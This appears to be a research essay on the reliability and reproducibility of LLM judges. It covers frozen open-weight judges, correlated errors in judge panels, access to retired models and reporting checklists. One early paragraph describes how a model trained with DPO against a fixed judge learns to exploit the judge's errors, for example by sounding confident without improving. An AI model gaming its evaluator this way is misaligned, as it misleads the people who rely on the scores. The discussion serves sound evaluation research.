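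An audit by Gao and colleagues showed that a hosting company may not run the published weights. Usami and colleagues note that recording a hash, a digital fingerprint of a file, identifies the file but doesn't prove which weights a remote service used. A team that wants a frozen judge therefore has to run it on hardware it controls. Zhang and Yang fixed each of their open-weight judges to a specific revision by its hash and released the seeds and raw outputs. The JudgeArena software saves the full configuration and the versions of its main software packages with every run. In ten years the old software may no longer run on available hardware, so a later team should first rescore some stored answers and check that the verdicts match.

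Teams can also train their models to score well with a fixed judge. A team could generate several answers to each prompt, have the judge pick the best and worst, and train on those pairs with DPO. The model would learn to give whatever answers the judge rewards, including those it rewards by mistake. If the judge overrates confident answers, the model will learn to sound more confident and will score higher without improving. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) note in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that judges' preferences already serve as training data for DPO and similar methods. Teams can do this with a closed judge too, but a downloadable one makes it cheaper and removes any limit on the number of attempts.

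Using one judge for training and another for testing reduces the problem, though perhaps less than researchers might hope. In Kohli's data, errors had an average correlation of 0.39 between judges from different model families, only slightly below the 0.44 for judges from the same family.

### Running both

Before replacing its judge, a team can run the old and new versions side by side for a while. Every model tested in that period gets a score from each, so the team can see whether the new judge changes the ranking. The extra scores also help the team interpret results from before the switch. This requires one more set of verdicts per model. At the price of Gemma 4 31B in the *JudgeArena* test, the 805 comparisons in AlpacaEval would cost about 20 cents.

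With two closed judges, a team can run both only until the provider shuts down the old one. A frozen open-weight judge avoids this deadline. The team can report scores from the best current judge as its main result and scores from the frozen judge as a second series that continues when the main judge changes. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist, encourages something similar by asking authors who use a proprietary judge whether they offer an open-source alternative. The team still needs to run a compatibility test, such as Zhang and Yang's, before switching its main judge.

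The frozen judge will eventually need replacing. A sensible time to replace it is when its accuracy on newly labelled answers falls well below that of a current open-weight judge. If the team has kept its old answers, it can score them all again with the new judge.

### Panels of judges

A panel of judges may make the choice less important, because no single version determines the score. If one of five judges becomes five points more lenient, the panel's average rises by only one point. But if the judges are closed models, each of the five has a retirement date, and together they provide less than five times the information of one judge.

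The reason is that judges make many of the same mistakes. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, their average is about as precise as that of this many independent judges:

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Kohli had nine judges from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 people. The correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1 / 0.391 = 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of these errors may reflect ambiguous sentences on which people also disagreed, but the correlation was similar (0.44) on RewardBench.

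The best single judge nearly matched or beat the panel in every test:

| Dataset | Panel's majority vote | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (logical relations) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI (logical relations) | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI (choosing an explanation) | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench (preferred answers) | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Other studies also found little or no clear gain from combining judges. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge panels was 0.06 points more accurate than the best single judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used the median score of several judges and found no clear gain over the best single judge on any of seven datasets.

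These comparisons are somewhat unfair to panels, because researchers need human labels to know which judge is best. On MNLI, the average judge in Kohli's panel was 67.5% accurate, 4.5 points below the panel itself. A panel is therefore a reasonable choice when a team has no labels for its task. With a few hundred labels, the team can look for a better single judge.

Choosing judges with different weaknesses helps more than adding similar ones. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, although they come from three companies. Between leading closed models and small open-weight ones, the correlation was 0.07. Combining six closed and five open-weight judges raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. On RewardBench, the majority vote of the three closed judges was still more accurate than the mixed panel's (93.3% against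 91.5%), because the open-weight judges made many more errors. The mixed panel did better on a safety dataset (71.3% against 68.0%), but the difference was only ten pairs out of 300.

Panels can also make a weak result look significant. Ten judges produce 1,000 verdicts on 100 prompts, but those verdicts are not independent observations. In simulated comparisons on one RewardBench category, treating them as independent produced a significant difference 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that used one observation per prompt.

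### Access to retired models

Providers could make the choice easier by keeping old judges available to researchers, even if only occasionally. For instance, a provider could load each retired snapshot for a few days a year and process queued scoring requests.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises researchers lasting access to every retired model. Once OpenAI shuts down a model, researchers can no longer use it through the standard API. Anthropic also retires models, but in November 2025 it committed to keeping the weights of all publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That commitment could allow future access but doesn't let anyone use the retired models now.

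According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic retired Claude 3 Opus on January 5, 2026, but still offers API access on request and intends to grant requests liberally. The model was one of the four judges that Li and colleagues compared on Arena-Hard, so researchers may still be able to repeat that part of their experiment. Anthropic does not commit to doing the same for other models, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number it serves.

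On its *Model deprecations* page, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model and acknowledges that researchers lose access for comparative studies. It removed Claude Sonnet 4 from its API on June 15, 2026, about two months after Norman and colleagues had tested it as a judge. Amazon Bedrock and Google's service set their own retirement dates, so a judge may remain available there for longer. A judge that remains available can still lose a setting. The API version of October 21, 2026 rejects the temperature parameter for every Claude model, so teams need an earlier API version to run older Claude judges at temperature 0.

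Releasing the weights of retired models would solve the access problem. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes a user's proposal that OpenAI release GPT-4o's weights without the training data or internal tools. Supporters of the campaign to save GPT-4o mostly miss it as a chatbot, but researchers would also regain a widely used judge.

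## What must a paper report for others to check its claim?

Once a provider retires a judge, readers can check only what the paper's authors saved and released. Readers can recompute the score from the judge's saved replies, have a judge rescore the saved answers, or generate new answers and have a judge score those. Each check needs more material than the one before it.

| Check | What the authors must release | What it can reveal | After the judge's retirement |
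|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute | The judge's raw replies, the parser and the aggregation script | Arithmetic mistakes, misread verdicts, unusual rules for ties | Works in full |
| Re-judge | Also the test prompts, the model's answers, the baseline answers, and the judge's prompt and settings | An inconsistent judge, or a result that depends on one judge | Works only with a different judge |
| Regenerate | Also the trained model, its chat template and its generation settings | Faulty or lucky answers | Gives new answers, but not the original judge's scores for them |

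To repeat the training as well, readers would need the data and the training code.

Recomputing scores from raw replies involves no language model, so it works as well in ten years as on the day of publication. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), a study of how judges assess whether documents are current, rescored every reply from its raw text, and every stored score matched. If a team releases only the parsed verdicts, readers can add them up but can't check whether the parser read the replies correctly.

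Re-judging rarely reproduces every verdict, even while the original judge is available. After changing how its software called the judges, the same team sent them a second time only the prompts whose replies came from its pilot study. The score changed on 7 of 1,152 items for GPT-5.5, 8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 12 for Claude Opus 4.5 and none for the open-weight Gemma 4 26B. None of the team's conclusions changed, though a full rerun might have changed more scores.

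After a closed judge is retired, researchers can still check whether a claim holds with another judge, but they can no longer test whether the old judge would give the same verdicts again. A team that used an open-weight judge and kept the files can still run that test.

Regenerating the answers is the most thorough check, but a different result is hard to explain because the answers, the judge or the software may have changed. For example, an SFT model scored 26.4 in one paper and 3.9 in another, with GPT-4.1 as the judge in both.

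### A reporting list

The list below covers all three checks. Most items cost nothing except the effort of saving a file.

| What to report | Failure it would expose |
|---|---|
| The judge name requested and the name the API returned | An alias that moved to a new model, or a host that redirected requests |
| The company that served the judge, and the dates of the calls | A server fault or a silent change during the experiment |
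| The judge's full prompt, including any system prompt | A new rubric under an old benchmark's name |
| Temperature, seed, reasoning effort and output limit | Avoidable noise, or replies that stop before the verdict |
| The baseline model's answers | Win rates against two different sets of baseline answers |
| The parser, its rule for unreadable replies and the number of failures for each method | A gap that the parser shrank, widened or created |
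| Every model answer and every raw judge reply | A wrong chat template, cut-off answers or misread verdicts |
| Results of repeated runs | A lead that disappears on the second run |
| Agreement with human labels, separately for each method | A judge that is more lenient with one method |
| Each method's score from a second judge | A lead that depends on one judge |

The dates on which a team called the judge matter because server bugs, like those that affected Claude in 2025, can make verdicts faulty even when the paper names the judge correctly. A reader can compare these dates with the provider's incident reports. A team can also test for changes during its own experiment. Several of the model names Sunkavalli used were aliases, so Sunkavalli had every judge score the same 12 essays at temperature 0 at the start of data collection, at the change of day and at the end. A test with 12 essays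 would probably miss a subtle change, but it could reveal a switch to a very different model.

Authors can't always report a judge's settings. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* reports that three of its four judges ran through a service on the data-science site Kaggle that chose the temperature and seed and did not disclose them. Writing "unknown, set by the service" is more useful than leaving the entry blank, because readers then know that they can't reproduce the run exactly.

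Authors should also report any departure from a benchmark's standard procedure. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from a multiple-choice test of virology skills. In its report on o3, OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. On the harder version that the test's developers recommend, in which the model must find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The test did not use a judge, but a change to a judged benchmark could hide a difference in the same way.

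### Unreadable replies

*SciIntBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether models comply with research-integrity norms, shows why papers should report how many of their judges' verdicts were unreadable. Two judges each assessed 21,600 answers. GPT-5.5 returned a readable verdict for 99.5% of them and Claude Opus 4.7 for 95.5%. The judges agreed on 96.3% of the 20,548 answers for which both verdicts were readable. Without the published counts, readers could not work out that overall agreement would have been 91.6% if the judges had disagreed on all of the other 1,052 answers.

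Some judges may also reply that they can't assess an answer. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, show how the treatment of these replies changes the result. In their example, a judge and a person each assess 100 items against a requirement and can answer "met", "not met" or "cannot assess". The same 100 pairs of labels give three different results:

| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Items counted | Agreement | Cohen's κ |
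|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the item | 70 | 71.4% | 0.42 |
| Count it as "not met" | 100 | 70.0% | 0.39 |
| Keep it as a third answer | 100 | 60.0% | 0.37 |

A judge could appear to improve by more than 11 points because a second paper left out the difficult items. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting how often the judge abstains, calls a tie or gives an invalid reply, and the rule for handling each case.

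### What an agreement figure leaves out

A single agreement figure doesn't show whether a judge mostly misses harmful answers or mostly raises false alarms. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore recommend publishing the confusion matrix, which counts each combination of human label and judge verdict. Readers need these counts to calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity if they later want to correct for its errors. Correlation coefficients can't replace the matrix, and for yes-or-no verdicts, reporting Pearson, Spearman and Kendall together adds nothing because all three are equal.

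The labels should also match the judge version and the methods under test. Guo argues that teams should validate any score threshold against current human decisions for each new version. He compared versions under three changes to the prompt and the calling software, and the newer judges still gave stricter verdicts under all of them. A team comparing two training methods needs labelled answers from both.

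A second judge also helps others check a claim, but only if the paper reports each method's score from that judge, because the few answers on which the judges disagree may determine which method scores higher. *SciIntBench* reports the judges' agreement for each type of prompt, which is more informative than the overall figure. Agreement was lowest for "covert" prompts, at 92.4%. Three people also labeled 1,000 answers, 200 for each type of prompt, and their agreement with the judges was lowest for covert prompts too.

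### Yang and colleagues' audit list

Yang and colleagues give a shorter list, which covers some risks that the one above leaves out:

| Risk | What to report | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The judges scored different subsets of the data | Number of valid items, number with readable verdicts, treatment of ties | A comparison of scores from different items |
| Parser errors | Success rate and the rule for failures | Apparent changes in accuracy |
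| Position and length bias | Results with the answers swapped and with padded answers | Distorted rankings |
| Judges on a panel make the same mistakes | Correlation between their errors as well as the number of judges | An exaggerated benefit from voting |
| Errors in a debate between judges | Raw replies, parser status and the verdict from each round | Credit to the debate for a change that the parser caused |
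| Overconfident statistics | Paired tests, a correction for multiple tests, and uncertainty intervals | False claims of improvement, or too much precision |

The fifth row comes from a problem in their own study. Two judges debated for up to three rounds about which of two answers was better. When the small Qwen3 1.7B debated with the much stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 31.7 points between the first round and the final verdict. But the software counted an unreadable reply in the first round as a vote for answer A, and in later rounds it kept the previous verdict. It did not save the raw replies or record which ones it had failed to read.

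Defaulting to A would be right about half the time if correct answers were evenly split between A and B. If many of the first replies were unreadable, accuracy could have risen just because the parser found more verdicts in later rounds. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure the effect of the debate without rerunning the experiment, and treat the result as a reason to keep better logs.

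Their list omits the judge's version, the dates of the calls and the prompt. It can help readers find a faulty measurement, but it wouldn't give them enough information to repeat a measurement.

### Binding rules and advice

Few rules require researchers to report these details, and conference checklists come closest for academic papers. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), machine learning conferences have widely adopted reporting standards that require authors to describe their models, datasets, code and experimental procedures. The best known of these standards is the reproducibility checklist that NeurIPS introduced in 2019. An author could describe the models, datasets, code and procedures in general terms without giving the judge's snapshot or releasing its replies.

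The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires AI companies that sign it to make their model evaluations reproducible. Signing is voluntary, and the requirement doesn't apply to academic papers.

The other standards are advice. STREAM is a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it for the reports that companies publish with new models. It has 28 criteria, three of which apply to LLM judges. A report gets a full point, half a point or nothing for each criterion.

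STREAM is stricter about the tested model than about the judge. Companies must state which version of the model they tested, and the sample text gives the time and date of each version. They can earn half a point for identifying the judge only as "GPT-4o", which doesn't specify a snapshot, and the other half for describing any fine-tuning or other modification.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. In July 2026 it published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance for outside organisations that test AI models. The guidance recommends using the same graders and rubrics for all the models in a comparison and keeping full logs of what the judge received and returned. However, it mostly concerns capability tests, and it excludes adversarial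 safety tests and tests of how a model tends to behave, which are the two main uses of judges in alignment research.

The table compares these two documents with the lists from Yang and colleagues and from Rao and Callison-Burch.

| Item | STREAM | NAAIMES | Yang and colleagues | Rao and Callison-Burch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's version | Model name, but no snapshot | Version and provider, though not explicitly for the judge | No | No |
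| Judge's prompt | One example, with redactions if necessary | Prompt templates | No | No |
| Unreadable replies | No | No | Success rate and rule | Rate and rule |
| Comparison with people | Yes, or another judge, or a reason for having neither | Yes, on a representative sample | No | Yes, with a confusion matrix |
| Raw judge replies | No | Keep them | Only for debates | No |

None of the four covers everything a reader needs. NAAIMES advises keeping judge logs, which is weaker than requiring their publication, because outsiders can't recompute a score from logs they can't access.

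In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST released draft voluntary guidance on the same subject, called AI 800-2, and accepted comments until March 31, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The July guidance from NAAIMES still links to that first draft.

In one response, *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University say the draft suggests that evaluators consider reporting results for each item as well as averages, and that it lists the release of transcripts as an "emerging practice". They want NIST to treat transcripts as a prerequisite for assessing the safety of AI agents. When they used a language model to check transcripts from a customer-service test, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which the final accuracy scores would not have revealed.

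*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends that evaluators explain exactly how they calculated each measure, including whether they used an LLM judge.

Software can make this reporting easier. Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, records prompts, answers, scores and settings in a log for each run. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of AI evaluation researchers, maintains Every Eval Ever, a shared format and public repository that can import results from Inspect and other tools. Teams using these tools should still check that their logs contain the judge's replies and not just the final scores.

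### How much do papers report now?

It is unclear how many papers give their judge's snapshot or release its verdicts. The closest available evidence suggests that good reporting is rare. Only 29.3% of the 212 papers in the review cited earlier gave the version of the language model they used. Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed 24 papers on LLM judges and found that the papers almost never presented their treatment of ties, refusals and invalid replies as a deliberate choice.

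The largest audit covers the settings of the tested models, not those of the judges. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 100,000 public results from 30 organisations. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric in these results, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. The temperature was missing from 93.9% and the maximum answer length from 95.6%. For 180 model-benchmark pairs, the researchers could compare developers' own reports with those of outside evaluators. Developers reported none of the basic settings, and outside evaluators reported 16.6%.

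For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported a result, so readers can rarely compare two sources. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences could be noise, since the threshold doesn't depend on benchmark size.

The audit's data also show how easily version details get lost. The same model can appear in different sources as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4", and Reuel and colleagues merge such names to compare results. This makes sense for a catalogue of tested models, but merging the names of a judge would hide whether a team had used a snapshot or an alias.

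Even detailed company reports leave out a lot. Reed and colleagues checked three model reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, choosing companies that were already among the most open about these tests. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and the other seven by none. OpenAI's o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. All three reports predate STREAM, and the totals cover every part of an evaluation, not just the judge.

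### A model disclosure

An appendix to an invented paper might read as follows. "Method Z" is the new training method, and the judge's name is also invented.

> We trained Llama 3 8B once with method Z and once with DPO, and compared each model's answers with the stored AlpacaEval 2 baseline answers on all 805 prompts. We called the judge, judge-x-2026-06-15, directly through the provider's API on September 14, 2026, and the API returned that name on every call. We used a temperature of 0, a limit of 1,000 output tokens and our own prompt, which does not allow ties. We randomized the order of the answers for each prompt and used the same order for both methods. Method Z won on 243 prompts (30.2%) and DPO on 211 (26.2%), a paired difference of 4.0 points (95% interval 1.0 to 6.9). The parser found no verdict in 12 of 1,610 replies (7 for Z and 5 for DPO), which we counted as losses. Counting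 them as wins would make the difference 4.2 points. We judged the same answers again on two later days and got differences of 3.6 and 4.3 points. Two people, who did not know which model had written which answer, labelled 100 prompts for each method. For Z, the judge agreed with 22 of their 30 preferences for the model and 62 of their 70 for the baseline. For DPO, it agreed with 20 of 28 and 66 of 72. We also ran Gemma 4 31B as a second judge on our own hardware. With this judge, Z won 41.0% of prompts and DPO 39.4%, a difference of 1.6 points (95% interval −1.5 to 4.7). We release all prompts, answers, raw judge replies, human labels and scripts, along with the hash of the Gemma files.

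Many papers would report only the 30.2% and 26.2%. Full disclosure makes the claim look weaker, because the second judge found no significant difference. People preferred Z's answers on 30 of 100 prompts and DPO's on 28, a gap far too small to be significant with so few labels. A careful reader would conclude that Z is ahead according to one judge and may or may not be better.

Readers can also tell from the disclosure that the team used its own prompt, so the 30.2% is not comparable with scores on the AlpacaEval 2 leaderboard. When the provider retires judge-x, readers can still recompute all the results and repeat the Gemma run.

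### Objections

Human labels are the expensive part of this reporting. At three minutes each, 200 labels take ten hours, and difficult answers may require experts. A second run with the same judge doubles the cost of judging, and an open-weight second judge may add well under a dollar per model. Storing the judge's replies is cheap, since a 500-token reply takes up about two kilobytes and 805 of them take up less than two megabytes.

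NAAIMES leaves open which practices evaluators with little money should put first. They could reasonably start by saving the answers and raw replies, because nobody can recover them later. Other researchers with those files can add human labels or a second judge.

Filling in forms also takes time. Reuel and colleagues note that researchers have not widely adopted this kind of documentation, partly because it repeats work they have already done. Software that logs the details automatically should help more than another questionnaire.

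Harmful content is a more serious obstacle for safety papers. A model's answers to adversarial prompts may include usable instructions for a weapon, and the judge's explanations may quote them. The team can still publish a table with an identifier and verdict for each answer, which lets readers recompute the score but not check the parser. It can also publish a hash of the full file, so that any researcher it later approves for access can check whether the file has changed.

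McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving dangerous details to an independent body, such as an AI safety institute, and including a statement from that body in the report. A large company can probably arrange this more easily than a small academic group.

A provider's terms of service may also limit what researchers can release. Some providers forbid customers to use a model's output to train a competing model, and a team that publishes thousands of judge replies can't control whether others train on them. Authors should check the terms before they start and say which files they had to withhold. Some closed models return only a summary of their reasoning, or none of it, so even a complete log may not show how the judge reached its verdict.

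The last objection is that readers may mistake a complete checklist for a valid result. Under STREAM, for example, a company that never compared its judge with people or with another judge can get full marks on the criterion about such comparisons by briefly explaining why it made none. McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM measures the quality of reporting and that a report can satisfy it even if the evaluation is badly flawed.

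In the audit by Reuel and colleagues, a result from a test that doesn't involve agents passes the reproducibility check if it includes the temperature and the maximum answer length. A judged score could therefore pass without any information about the judge.

Full reporting would not by itself have corrected the biology exam scores in Fiedler's study, where both judges ranked the two models wrongly. Reviewers should therefore do more than confirm that the files exist. They can recompute a main score and read a few dozen of the judge's replies, especially those that favoured the new method.
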